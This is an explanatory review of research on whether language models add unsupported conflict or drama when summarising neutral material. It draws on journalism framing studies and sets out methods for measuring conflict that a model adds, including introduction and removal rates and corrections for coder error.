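# Do Language Models Impose Conflict Narratives on Neutral Factual Material?

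## News values, frames and conflict

People often ask large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to summarise a report, shorten a news article or turn a list of dates into a short biography. Even when such a retelling gets every fact right, it can change the story around the facts. The question here is whether language models tend to do this by adding disagreement, struggle or drama that the source does not contain.

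Suppose a source reads, "In 2011 Anna Meyer left the university and founded a software company," and a summary reads, "In 2011 Meyer broke with the university and founded a software company." The summary has the year, the person and both events right, but "broke with" implies a quarrel that the source doesn't mention. Narrative inflation is a convenient name for conflict, drama or significance that an output adds without support from its source.

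The evidence on whether language models impose conflict narratives on neutral material is mixed. Some studies find that models frame their material more than human writers do, while others find that they mute emotion, smooth over disagreement and prefer positive endings. Most of this research measures framing, sentiment or emotion rather than conflict itself, so the answer depends a good deal on what each study counted. Journalism researchers have studied those distinctions in human writing since the 1960s.

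A language model learns its writing habits in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. In the second stage, developers usually train it on examples of good answers and then use preference tuning, in which people, or a model of their judgments, compare several answers to the same request and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Either stage could in principle teach a model to add conflict or to avoid it. The news and fiction in the corpus contain many conflicts between people, and raters might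 reward either vivid writing or a calm, agreeable tone.

### What makes an event news

News values are the criteria, such as conflict, bad news and surprise, by which journalists select and present events. Most later work on them starts from *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), which examined how events abroad became news in the Norwegian press and proposed twelve factors that make this more likely. As *What Is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2001) summarizes them, an event is more likely to become news if it fits the rhythm of publication, has only one clear meaning, is unexpected, involves powerful countries or people, can be told as the actions of named people, or is negative. Conflict is not one of the twelve, so a quarrel would have had to qualify under another factor, most obviously negativity.

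Galtung and Ruge added three hypotheses. The selection hypothesis is that the more factors an event satisfies, the more likely it is to become news. The distortion hypothesis is that journalists who have chosen an item accentuate whatever made it newsworthy. The replication hypothesis is that selection and distortion recur at every step between the event and the reader. Distortion bears most directly on summaries. A model that summarises a given article does not select the event, but its output still depends on which details it keeps and how it words them. Replication suggests that small accentuations could accumulate each time a text is retold.

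They were careful about how much they had established. Their material was 1,262 press cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, from four newspapers, and they wrote that the paper hypothesised the factors and did not demonstrate them. (They also urged journalists to try to counteract all twelve.)

Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill, both former journalists, tested the list on 1,276 lead stories from the pages of three British newspapers in March 1999. They found a reference to something negative in 454 of them, a little over a third. They often could not tell from the printed story whether a property belonged to the event or to the way it was reported, a problem that recurs in every study of added conflict. Unambiguity was the most frequent factor, found in 589 stories, but many of these were unambiguous accounts of highly ambiguous matters, such as NATO's bombing of Serbia. The *Daily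 Mail* presented Britain's new minimum wage as bad news for both employers and employees, when it could equally have presented it as good news for one or both.

Harcup and O'Neill replaced the twelve factors with ten news values of their own. Conflict still had no entry. It served as an example under "bad news", next to tragedy, while "an unfolding drama" came under entertainment. Fifteen years later Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, repeated the exercise with 711 page leads from ten British papers, and this time they found some of their own categories too broad. They accepted an argument by the media scholar Angela Phillips that conflict belongs in any such list in its own right. The revised list has fifteen values, and three of them divide up the old territory:

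- conflict, which covers controversies, arguments, splits, strikes, fights, insurrections and warfare;
- bad news, which covers death, injury, defeat and loss;
- drama, which covers escapes, accidents, searches, sieges, rescues, battles and court cases.

The categories still overlap. Battles count as drama and warfare as conflict, and rescues, which were an example of good news in 2001, are now an example of drama. The distinction still matters for interpreting the numbers. Harcup and O'Neill classed 442 of the 711 stories (62 per cent) as bad news, but they used the 2001 list, in which an argument between ministers and a fatal accident could both count as bad news, so the figure doesn't show how common conflict was.

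### Frames and the conflict frame

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition of framing in 1993. On his account, to frame something is to select some parts of it and make them more salient in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. De Vreese notes in *News framing* that Entman located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. Studies of model output deal almost entirely with the text.

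Flemish newspapers framed the Belgians who went to fight in Syria in four different ways. Boesman, Berbers and colleagues (2015), in *The news is in the frame*, analysed 86 stories from four newspapers in the spring of 2013, when the subject was new, and reconstructed with the reporters how 30 of them came about. Early stories drew on the Arab Spring and presented the young men as freedom fighters. Others drew on the war on terror and presented them as terrorists. Once the parents began to speak, stories also described them as missing children taken by press gangs. Finally, the papers settled on something like the Faust legend, in which an evil seducer had corrupted the boy next door. Each frame suggested a different cause for the same departures, and therefore a different remedy. In the Faust version, getting rid of the recruiter solves the problem.

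A conflict frame stresses disagreement or confrontation between people, groups, institutions or countries. *Framing European Politics* (Semetko and Valkenburg, 2000), the usual reference, includes a motive in its definition, describing the emphasis on conflict "as a means of capturing audience interest". Semetko and Valkenburg studied Dutch newspapers and television news around the Amsterdam summit of 1997. Coders answered yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether it reflected disagreement, and their answers gave the story a score from 0 to 1 for each of five frames. Across 2,612 stories, the conflict frame averaged 0.39, second to the frame that attributes responsibility for a problem, at 0.50.

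The conflict frame scored 0.49 in *NRC Handelsblad*, the most serious of the papers, compared with 0.32 in the more sensational *Telegraaf* and 0.17 in a television programme devoted to lighter news. Serious outlets carry more politics, and politics involves a lot of disagreement. The conflict frame is therefore distinct from sensationalism, and writing in a sober style does not prevent it.

Researchers disagree about whether conflict is a frame. Boesman and colleagues prefer to treat it as a news value, arguing that the label "conflict" alone gives an audience little guidance about how to understand what happened, whereas "David versus Goliath" gives a great deal. They also found that reporters use news values to select events and then add more through the way they tell the story. This finding matters more than the label for judging a summary, because if newsworthiness can be added during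 the writing, a text about an event without conflict can still become a conflict story.

### Conflict passed on and conflict added

Semetko and Valkenburg's measure captures whether a news story contains conflict, but not whether the conflict came from the event or the reporter. A story about a furious row in parliament scores high even if the reporter describes it plainly.

*Towards A Typology of Conflict Frames*, by Guus Bartholomé, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese, distinguishes conflict frames along two dimensions. The first, substantiveness, is whether the conflict concerns policies, ideas and values or strategy, personal attacks and insults. The second, intervention, is how much the journalist contributes to the conflict frame, as opposed to passing on conflict from the source. It ranges from a detached description of who disagreed with whom to interpreting the dispute, passing judgment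 on the politicians or openly doubting their competence.

The researchers collected 1,536 articles from four Dutch newspapers and four news websites, with half of the sampled days from an ordinary period and half from the run-up to the 2015 elections. Software picked out the articles that contained conflict, and five coders then answered yes-or-no questions about each. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups questions whose answers tend to go together, produced five clusters: intervention, substance, personal attacks, strategy and incivility. The five-part model fit the data poorly at first and became acceptable only after the researchers dropped one question and loosened some of the model's assumptions, so they present the typology as a first step.

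On a scale from 0 to 1, intervention reached 0.29 in the print edition of *de Volkskrant*, a quality paper, and only 0.08 on the website of the public broadcaster. Substance scored between 0.51 and 0.67 in every outlet. By these measures, a typical Dutch conflict story dealt with policy and contained little of the journalist's own voice. Intervention was higher in quality papers than in tabloids, and higher in print than online, although the paper's abstract gives the print-online comparison the wrong way round.

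These scores measure only intervention that a reader can see, so they may not capture a reporter's decision to replace "disagreed" with "clashed". The best evidence on less visible intervention comes from interviews with sixteen Dutch political journalists and editors in *Manufacturing Conflict?* (Bartholomé, Lecheler and de Vreese, 2015). The interviews averaged about 45 minutes and included short hypothetical news situations, to get people to describe what they would do as well as what they believed. Most said that they did not exaggerate conflicts, though several thought that other journalists did, particularly at the largest tabloid. Their accounts of their daily work were more revealing, and three practices stand out.

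Most of the journalists described a tendency to word a conflict as sharply as the facts allow, especially in headlines. One mentioned putting phrases such as "on collision course" in the title and leaving the nuance to the body of the article. Another admitted to exaggerating a little in headlines because dull ones do not make people read on.

Journalists orchestrate conflict by looking through the political agenda for subjects on which the governing parties are known to differ, and then asking about them. Their questions can steer politicians. One interviewee would let a politician know that an attack on a colleague would be worth reporting, and described this as "thinking along" rather than inciting anything.

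Journalists can make a dispute look more serious by suggesting that it might lead to a resignation or a cabinet crisis. One editor said that journalists always try to make a story look worse this way, though they know that 99 per cent of conflicts end in a compromise. Such speculation is attractive because it requires no false statement of fact.

Reporters can create conflict frames without seeking drama, simply by trying to be fair. If a party member criticises the leader, a reporter seeking balance asks the leader to respond, and perhaps whether the critic should now fear for his position, which turns a single remark into an exchange. *Towards A Typology of Conflict Frames* argues that the routine of balancing competing positions often brings in criticism of the other actors or attacks on them, and so contributes to conflict frames by itself. *Who's Afraid of Conflict?*, a 2014 study by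 Schuck, Vliegenthart and de Vreese, describes similarly mixed motives for covering conflict, which attracts attention and signals relevance but also helps journalists meet standards of critical and balanced reporting.

Sixteen interviews in one country can show that these practices exist but not how common they are, and people have reasons to describe their own work favorably. But Bartholomé and colleagues cite independent support from Regula Hänggli and Hanspeter Kriesi, whose research on a Swiss referendum campaign suggested that politicians' own frames contain less contestation than journalists' versions of them.

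Applying this research to language models requires some care. A model writing a summary can sharpen a verb or add speculation about what might follow, but it cannot orchestrate a conflict by calling a party leader, as a reporter can. The nearest equivalent would be to set two statements from the source against each other although neither was a reply to the other, and a request for a balanced summary might encourage this. In one respect, models are much easier to study than reporters, because the source of a summary is usually a document that a researcher can compare with the output line by line, whereas nobody can fully reconstruct the political events behind a news story.

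### Negativity in the event and in the wording

Günther Lengauer, Frank Esser and Rosa Berganza proposed a parallel distinction for negativity in 2011, which Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) restate in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*. Some negativity comes from the event, so an accurate report of a flood that killed twelve people is negative whoever writes it. Other negativity comes from the journalist's language, as when the report calls the rescue effort shambolic, and only this kind is a fault in a writer or a model.

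The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Talaga and colleagues cite a finding by Sacerdote and others that 91 per cent of COVID-19 coverage in American outlets was negative, against 54 per cent elsewhere. Since the virus was the same, the gap looks like a matter of selection and wording, but some of it may reflect the pandemic's different course in different countries.

Talaga and colleagues deliberately counted both kinds together. In about six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries, they estimated that 12.6 per cent were negative. This is far below the 62 per cent of bad news that Harcup and O'Neill found, but the two figures are hardly comparable because Harcup and O'Neill examined the most prominent stories in British newspapers, Talaga and colleagues examined everything the organisations posted, and the definitions differ. Negative posts drew about 15 per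 cent fewer reactions and 13 per cent fewer comments than the rest, with no clear overall difference in shares, which is surprising given the common assumption that negativity always increases engagement. Because this result concerns negativity, it does not show how readers respond to conflict.

### What conflict frames do to readers

Adding conflict to a summary is an error whatever its effects, because the source does not support it. The effects of conflict framing vary, and some are harmful. *Towards A Typology of Conflict Frames* cites experiments and surveys in which people who had seen conflict-laden television coverage approved less of politicians, and in which uncivil political argument eroded trust. Findings on support for particular policies are mixed.

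The benefits of conflict framing show up in voter turnout. The reasoning is that visible disagreement lets citizens see that something is at stake and that the choice between the sides matters. In the largest test, *Who's Afraid of Conflict?* (2014), Schuck, Vliegenthart and de Vreese examined the mobilising effect of conflict framing at the 2009 European elections, combining an analysis of 48,982 news items with a two-wave survey of 32,411 people in 21 countries. Bartholomé and colleagues also cite work by de Vreese that links conflict frames to more balanced thoughts about an issue.

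Much of the apparent contradiction may come from lumping different conflicts together. In a 2004 study by Min, substantive conflict over policy raised turnout, while personal attacks made people less likely to vote. A model that removes real policy disagreements from its summaries would therefore also serve readers poorly. All of these studies concern journalism, mostly about politics, and none tested text written by a language model.

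### Framing, conflict, drama and negativity

People discussing how models retell a source often confuse four things. The table applies each to the invented sentence about Anna Meyer, who left a university in 2011 and founded a software company.

| Addition | Retelling | What the reader now believes without support |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | "Meyer took her ideas out of the university and into the market." | The departure was about commercialising research. |
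| Conflict | "Meyer broke with the university and founded a software company." | Meyer and the university were at odds. |
| Drama | "Meyer staked everything on a software company." | The stakes were high and the outcome uncertain. |
| Negativity | "Meyer gave up a stalled university career and founded a software company." | Something had gone badly. |

Framing is the widest of the four concepts, since conflict is one possible frame among many. Conflict, drama and negativity overlap but are not the same. A rescue at sea is dramatic but ends happily. A flood is negative but need not involve opponents, and two economists can disagree about interest rates in cheerful language. A program that scores valence, meaning how positive or negative the emotion in a text is, would mark the flood as negative and could easily miss the economists' disagreement. A framing rate, the share of texts judged to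 carry any interpretive frame, would count too much. It would include both the sentence about taking ideas to market and the one about breaking with the university, though only the second contains an invented quarrel.

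## How to measure conflict that a model adds

A faithful summary of an article about a strike will contain conflict, so to measure what a model adds, researchers need to compare each output with its source. A coder, either a person or a program, answers the same questions about both texts, and the researcher checks whether the answers differ within each pair.

Coders should not know which texts are sources and which are summaries, because someone who expects a model to dramatise will tend to find drama. The researcher can shuffle the texts and give each source and its summary to different coders. Where their answers differ, someone compares the two texts to find the wording that caused the difference and check whether the source supports it.

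### The two questions

The usual questions for identifying a conflict frame are based on Semetko and Valkenburg's list. *Teaching the Computer to Code Frames in News* (Burscher, Odijk and colleagues, 2014) worded the disagreement question for Dutch front pages as "Does the item reflect disagreement between parties, individuals, groups or countries?" The two-sides question is whether the item refers to "two sides or more than two sides of the problem". One "yes" is enough for a text to count as having a conflict frame. *Towards A Typology of Conflict Frames* used the same questions and rule to select its articles.

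Here is an invented biography of 60 words, to which a careful coder would answer "no" twice:

> Lena Hartmann was born in Altenried in 1961. She trained as an architect and joined the town's planning office in 1988. In 1998 she published a plan for a tram line to the university. That year the mayor, Karl Brandt, opened two new bus routes. The tram line opened in 2006. Hartmann left the office in 2010 to teach drawing.

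The table gives one faithful summary and three that add conflict, one for each way the Dutch journalists described: sharper wording, setting people against each other, and speculation.

| Summary | Text | Disagreement? | Two sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Hartmann worked in Altenried's planning office from 1988 to 2010 and published a plan for a university tram line." | No | No |
| Sharper wording | "Hartmann published a plan for a university tram line and stormed out of the planning office in 2010." | Yes | No |
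| People set against each other | "In 1998 Hartmann called for a tram line to the university, but the mayor, Karl Brandt, favoured buses." | Arguable | Yes |
| Speculation | "In 1998 Hartmann published a plan for a tram line, a step that could have cost her the mayor's support." | Arguable | No |

"Stormed out" replaces a single word of the source, and the disagreement question is enough to detect it. The sentence about trams and buses is harder because a strict coder could object that neither person criticises the other, but the two-sides question settles that case. Speculation is the hardest because the summary describes a dispute that might have happened but did not, so the coding instructions need an explicit rule for it. A sensible rule is to count a possible dispute as conflict whenever the text mentions it, then compare the text with the source to see whether the model added it.

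The two-sides question is looser than the disagreement question. In the 6,030 political stories that Burscher and colleagues collected, coders answered "yes" to the first for 69 per cent of stories and to the second for 52 per cent. (Under the one-"yes" rule, at least 69 per cent of the stories should have carried a conflict frame, but the paper reports 61 per cent.) A biography that lists the benefits and drawbacks of a bridge design refers to two sides of a problem even if it describes no disagreement. A study of neutral material should therefore report the answers to each question as well as the combined result.

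### Introduction rate and removal rate

Each pair has one of four outcomes. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 sources, of which 200 contain conflict, and the coding is perfect:

| | Output with conflict | Output without conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source with conflict | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Source without conflict | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The introduction rate is the share of sources without conflict whose outputs contain conflict, here 40 of 800, or 5 per cent. The removal rate is the share of sources with conflict whose outputs contain none, here 60 of 200, or 30 per cent.

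Overall, conflict falls from 20 per cent of the sources to 18 per cent of the outputs. A researcher who compared only those totals would report that the model slightly reduces conflict, and would miss the 40 neutral texts that gained some. The totals can even match while the model makes both kinds of error. If the model removed conflict from 30 per cent of the sources that had it and added it to 7.5 per cent of the neutral sources (60 texts), the overall share would stay at 20 per cent. So a finding that models "reduce conflict on average" does not show whether they add conflict to neutral material.

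Neither rate measures exaggeration. If the source reports a mild disagreement and the summary turns it into a feud, both texts get a "yes" and the pair looks faithful. To detect exaggeration in the 140 pairs where both texts got a "yes," a researcher needs questions about degree, such as those in *Towards A Typology of Conflict Frames* about the writer's intervention and about insulting or belittling language. A higher score for the summary than for its source would suggest that the model intensified the dispute.

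### Correcting for coder error

When added conflict is rare, a coder who makes few mistakes can still wrongly flag more texts than they correctly identify. Suppose a coder recognises 80 per cent of the texts that contain conflict (the coder's sensitivity) and wrongly reports conflict in 5 per cent of the texts that contain none (the false positive rate). If 40 of the 800 summaries of neutral sources contain added conflict, the coder finds 32 of them and wrongly flags 38 of the other 760. The study therefore reports 70 cases, more than half of them mistakes, and a rate of 8.75 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent.

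In general:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the figures above, this is (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.0375 ÷ 0.75, which recovers the true rate of 5 per cent. Epidemiologists correct surveys of rare diseases in the same way.

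The correction depends heavily on the estimated false positive rate. With an estimate of 3 per cent, the same observed 8.75 per cent would be corrected to 7.5 per cent, and with an estimate of 7 per cent, to 2.4 per cent. Estimating the rate precisely requires many neutral texts. A coder who wrongly flags 5 texts out of 100 could have a long-run false positive rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, whereas 50 out of 1,000 narrows the range to between 4 and 6.5 per cent. Many validation studies include few neutral texts or none, which makes their accuracy figures hard to use here.

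Mistakes in coding the sources also distort the measurement. The same coder would miss the conflict in 40 of the 200 sources that have it and label them neutral. Most summaries of those 40 sources would keep the conflict and so appear to have added it. If the coder's mistakes on a source and on its summary are unrelated, the observed introduction rate in this example rises from 8.75 to about 11 per cent, more than twice the true figure. The formula does not correct this error, because it assumes that every source labelled neutral is neutral. The best remedy is to have several people check the sources carefully by hand. They need to do this only once, since the same sources can be used to test any number of models.

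Coding errors matter less when comparing two writers than when estimating one writer's rate. If the same coder judges summaries by a model and by a person, with the same error rates on both, false positives raise both figures equally and cancel out in the difference. The observed gap is then the true gap multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is 0.75 in this example. An imperfect coder can therefore still show fairly reliably that a model adds more conflict than a human writer, even if the absolute rates measured for both are unreliable.

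### How well people recognise conflict frames

Raw agreement between coders can be misleading when a category is rare. Two people who each label a random 5 per cent of texts as conflict, without reading any, will agree on about 90 per cent of all the texts. Researchers therefore report statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for the agreement expected by chance. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

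By that standard, trained coders agree only moderately well on the two questions. Burscher and colleagues had pairs of coders read 156 political stories. The pairs agreed 72 per cent of the time on the disagreement question (alpha 0.47), 70 per cent on the two-sides question (alpha 0.41) and 77 per cent on the conflict frame as a whole (alpha 0.51). The researchers acknowledged that this was not optimal. Coders in *Towards A Typology of Conflict Frames* did better on the more specific follow-up questions, with an average alpha of 0.70 for questions about the journalist's intervention and 0.67 for questions about substance.

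A narrower definition raises agreement further. In *Conflict or Strategy?*, Sobhy (2026) studied French headlines about the radical-left La France insoumise and the radical-right Rassemblement National. Sobhy counted a headline as conflict only if it contained an explicit verb of confrontation, such as "attacks" or "denounces", directed at a named actor. Two researchers agreed on 90 per cent of 400 headlines, with a kappa of 0.76. But this rule would miss both the "trams but buses" summary of Hartmann's life and the speculative one, because neither contains such a verb. It might also miss "stormed out".

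Coders sometimes disagree because they read the categories differently, and adding more coders does not fix this. In *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025), two experts coded 30 articles for how each story treated conflict, among other things. They disagreed systematically about conflict, repeatedly confusing stories that fuel a resolution with stories that prevent a conflict. Discussion between coders helps. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) coded American coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic for seven frames specific to that subject, such as public health failure. The two coders' kappa rose from 0.57 in the first round to 0.84 in the second, after they discussed their differences. None of the seven was the conflict frame, but the lesson also applies to coding conflict.

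Agreement between coders does not show that they are right, since both can make the same mistake. For *Developing a synthetic news corpus to validate generic frame detection methods*, Chan, Freudenthaler and Müller (2024) tested coders on articles whose intended frame was known. Four master's students wrote 100 news articles on randomly assigned combinations of topic and frame, and edited one another's work to make sure that the intended frame came across. Two communication scholars with doctorates then chose which of five frames each article carried. On average, they identified the conflict frame in 55 per cent of the articles written to convey it. One scored 67 per cent and the other 43 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

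That result probably makes people look worse at detecting conflict than they are. There were only 21 conflict articles, and the experts had to choose a single frame for each article, though they complained that many contained elements of several. When Chan and colleagues revealed the intended frame afterwards, the experts generally accepted it for the conflict articles. A yes-or-no question about conflict avoids the forced choice. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat one person's labels as the truth, particularly because the experts were sometimes confident and wrong.

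### How well programs recognise conflict frames

A study of thousands of summaries needs automatic coding. Burscher and colleagues trained a program on hand-coded stories, using only the words each story contained and how often they occurred. The program matched the human label for conflict in 80 per cent of cases when it was trained to predict the frame directly, and in 77 per cent when it was trained to answer the two questions and the answers were combined. Its accuracy fell to between 69 and 75 per cent when it learned from two newspapers and then coded a third. Accuracy could fall further if a program trained on news were used to code biographies.

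Later work mostly uses BERT, a small language model that researchers train further on labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Its results are often given as an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real conflict texts that BERT finds, and precision is the share of the texts it flags that really are conflict. *Finding frames with BERT* (Jumle, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) reported an F1 of 0.90 for conflict in web pages about Swiss pension referendums. BERT found 76 of the 83 conflict paragraphs and wrongly flagged 1 of 953 paragraphs without a frame.

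There is reason to doubt that this false positive rate would hold elsewhere. If it did, the correction in the previous section would hardly matter. The program matched the labels on 98 per cent of paragraphs, while the research assistant who wrote most of those labels and a second coder had a kappa of 0.74 on a trial set of 35. A program that matches one person's labels much better than another person does has probably either learned the first person's habits or been tested on paragraphs similar to those it was trained on.

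Jumle (2026), in *Clash of the models*, repeated the exercise with a larger collection that included a referendum on the environment. One coder labelled 2,959 paragraphs by hand. Only 124 of them, or 4.2 per cent, carried a conflict frame, and 68.3 per cent carried no frame at all. The conflict share is low partly because the coder recorded only the dominant frame in each paragraph, so a quarrel in a paragraph mainly about costs would count as economic. Still, the figures show how rare conflict can be outside front-page news, whereas Burscher and colleagues found it in most front-page political stories.

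Jumle then trained five variants of BERT. On a test set, they reached F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.82 for conflict, well below the earlier 0.90, and classified 75 to 78 per cent of all paragraphs correctly. The test set had only 25 conflict paragraphs, so the ranking of the variants means little. More seriously for measuring added conflict, Jumle removed the unframed paragraphs before training and testing, so how often the variants would label neutral text as conflict remains unmeasured. The published precision and recall imply that they mislabelled roughly 3 to 6 per cent of paragraphs with some other frame as conflict. Jumle notes that a two-step procedure, in which one program first separated framed from unframed paragraphs, worked better.

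General-purpose language models can code text from written instructions, without training on labelled examples, but they can find conflict where there is none. In an early attempt, *Human Interest or Conflict?*, Alonso del Barrio, Tiel and Gatica-Perez (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, transcripts of 2,000 items from two Dutch current affairs programmes and asked which of five frames was the most likely. The model recognised 162 of the 211 conflict items in one programme and 173 of the 256 in the other, about 72 per cent overall. It also gave the conflict label to 668 of the roughly 1,530 other items, a false positive rate of about 44 per cent. At that rate, it would find conflict in nearly half of a set of neutral summaries.

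The model labelled as conflict two thirds of the items that the human annotator had labelled as attributing responsibility. The annotator suggested that the model might be treating any case of one party blaming another as conflict. The annotator also thought that some items were very neutral and would have liked a "no frame" option, but there wasn't one. Any prompt for coding summaries should include that option or, better, ask only about conflict. The human labels came from one person working through garbled automatic transcripts, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been defensible.

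Sobhy's newer design avoids several of these problems. Three open-weight models, from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI, each coded 28,592 headlines under the narrow definition, with examples in the prompt of headlines that should not count. The majority vote determined the final label, and all three models agreed on the conflict label for 85.5 per cent of headlines. A majority vote removes errors that only one model makes, but not errors that all three share, for instance because they learned from similar text. Sobhy therefore checked the labels against the 400 headlines that people had coded, many of which were deliberately chosen from those on which the models had disagreed.

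Better models may still over-report. Kunjar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, reached a kappa of 0.63 against the final human labels for their mpox frames, about as good as the human coders before they discussed their labels. Two open-weight models scored between 0.46 and 0.52 and produced many false positives, and the BERT variants scored 0.41 and 0.45. Breaking the task into simpler questions helped only slightly. The April 2026 revision of *Decoding News Narratives* (2024) still described the reliability of language models for framing analysis as "insufficiently understood". The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all the models in these studies and may well do better, but researchers who use a newer model still have to measure its error rates on the kind of neutral text they are studying. The coding model should also differ from the model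 under test, because a model might not detect its own habits.

### Why sentiment scores cannot stand in for conflict

Sentiment analysis, in which a program scores how positive or negative a text is, is easy to run and widely available, but a fall in sentiment is not a reliable sign of added conflict. A text can be negative without containing conflict, and a model could add both a quarrel and its happy resolution, leaving the sentiment score unchanged or higher. For example, "After a long battle with the mayor, Hartmann triumphed and the town got its beloved tram" would probably score as positive even though the battle is invented.

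Much real conflict is also polite. *Towards A Typology of Conflict Frames* examined Dutch articles that all contained conflict, yet the average incivility by outlet was only 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that looks for hostile language would miss many policy disputes.

A general measure of negativity can hide opposite differences between parties, because it blends conflict framing with other kinds of negative coverage. In Sobhy's results, headlines about La France insoumise used a conflict frame more often than those about the Rassemblement National (13.8 per cent against 8.7). Headlines about the Rassemblement National more often presented the party as illegitimate (31.2 per cent against 25.7), although the coding of legitimacy was less reliable.

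Sentiment is also hard to code. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of how the media framed a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two people labeled 153 items as positive, neutral or negative. Their kappa was only 0.37, mainly because they disagreed about whether headlines on the response to the outbreak were neutral or positive. It rose to 0.78 with only two categories. A study of neutral sources has to make the same kind of judgment about what is neutral.

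### Controls

Longer summaries are more likely to be marked "yes" for invented conflict because each sentence is another chance to include some. If each sentence had a 1 per cent chance of containing invented conflict, a summary of five sentences would contain some about 5 per cent of the time, and one of twenty sentences about 18 per cent of the time. A model that writes longer summaries would then seem to add more conflict than one that writes shorter summaries, even if their rates per sentence were the same. Short summaries raise the removal rate, since a fifty-word summary of a long report may reasonably leave out a minor dispute. The simplest control is to set the same word limit for every writer and check that they kept to it.

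The share of sources that contain conflict varies widely by genre, from most political stories on Dutch front pages to about one in twenty-four of the Swiss paragraphs. Even within political news, *Towards A Typology of Conflict Frames* found that conflict stories had more personal attacks and less policy before an election than at other times. A model may also have learned that political articles usually contain an argument and that encyclopedia entries usually don't. Studies should therefore report rates separately for each genre, along with the coder's error rates for that genre.

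The baseline should be a plain request to summarise the text using only what it contains. If a user asks for a gripping account of a scientist's life, drama in the answer is weak evidence that the model imposes conflict. From the baseline, the researcher can change one element at a time, for example by asking for a "balanced" or an "engaging" summary. Testing several wordings of the plain request would also help show whether the result depends on phrasing.

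Comparing the model's summaries with human summaries of the same sources shows how much of the added conflict is specific to the model. People also replace neutral verbs with stronger ones, so a model's introduction rate of 5 per cent has to be judged against the rate for careful human writers, which might be 1 per cent or 8 per cent. The human writers should get the same instructions and word limit as the model. Existing summaries, such as the opening paragraph of a news story, are a poor substitute because their writers may have known things that the article doesn't mention, and may have been trying to attract readers.

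Finally, a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a faithful summary once and one that adds conflict the next time. If each of 800 neutral sources is summarised once, an introduction rate of 5 per cent could mean that 40 sources nearly always lead the model to add conflict, or that every source carries a one-in-twenty risk. Ten summaries of each source would separate the two cases, which have different remedies, since a person can look for what the 40 sources have in common. However, ten summaries of the same source do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence, so the margin of error still depends largely on the number of sources. With one summary for each of the 800 sources, an observed rate of 5 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 3.7 and 6.7 per cent, even if the coder makes no mistakes.

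## Summaries of news articles

To show that a model adds conflict to the news, a study would need to compare the model's summaries with both the original articles and what a careful person would have written. Two studies each made only one of these comparisons, and neither measured conflict. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared language models' summaries with sentences by BBC journalists, measuring framing of any kind. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with their sources, measuring sentiment.

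### How often models frame BBC stories

Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark, FIFO, contains 15,499 summaries that 27 systems, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude, generated from BBC articles. The articles come from XSum, a standard collection for testing summarisers, in which the human summary is the single sentence that introduced the story on the BBC's website. Reducing an article to one sentence forces the writer to choose what to stress, so XSum is well suited to studying framing. Pastorino and Moosavi took the summaries from two existing collections from 2024, one of them from a paper Moosavi co-wrote. The collections cover different parts of XSum, so each has its own human baseline.

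A summary counts as framed if it presents the article through "an identifiable interpretive lens", for instance by stressing one aspect, using evaluative words or assigning responsibility. It counts as not framed if it only conveys the core event. A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano) labelled every summary by majority vote. An expert in linguistics then labelled 320 randomly chosen summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. The jury's labels agreed with the expert's with a kappa of 0.616, which is respectable for such a subjective judgment.

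In one article in the collection, the BBC reported a study which found that people in South Africa were selling donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. One of the systems wrote instead that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products containing animals. It left out the kinds of animal, which were the surprising part of the finding. Pastorino and Moosavi point out that both sentences can be compatible with the facts. Only the system's version implies that the matter is grave and getting worse.

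Many of the larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, framed more often than the BBC's writers did. Smaller ones such as BART and FLAN-T5 often framed less, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0012). The smaller models' low rates may partly reflect bad writing, since a summary can be too muddled to carry a frame. Within a family of models such as T5 or GPT, however, the larger versions tended to frame slightly less (a correlation of −0.44), so Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that training matters more than size.

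The BBC journalists' own framing rate depended heavily on the subject. They framed about 53 per cent of political stories, the highest share among the six topics, and 31 per cent of health and science stories, the lowest. Nearly all the large models had higher rates than the journalists in politics, and many did in health and science, where readers have more reason to expect neutrality. The journalists framed stories about conflicts and crime less often than political ones. A plain report of a battle describes conflict but need not be framed in FIFO's sense.

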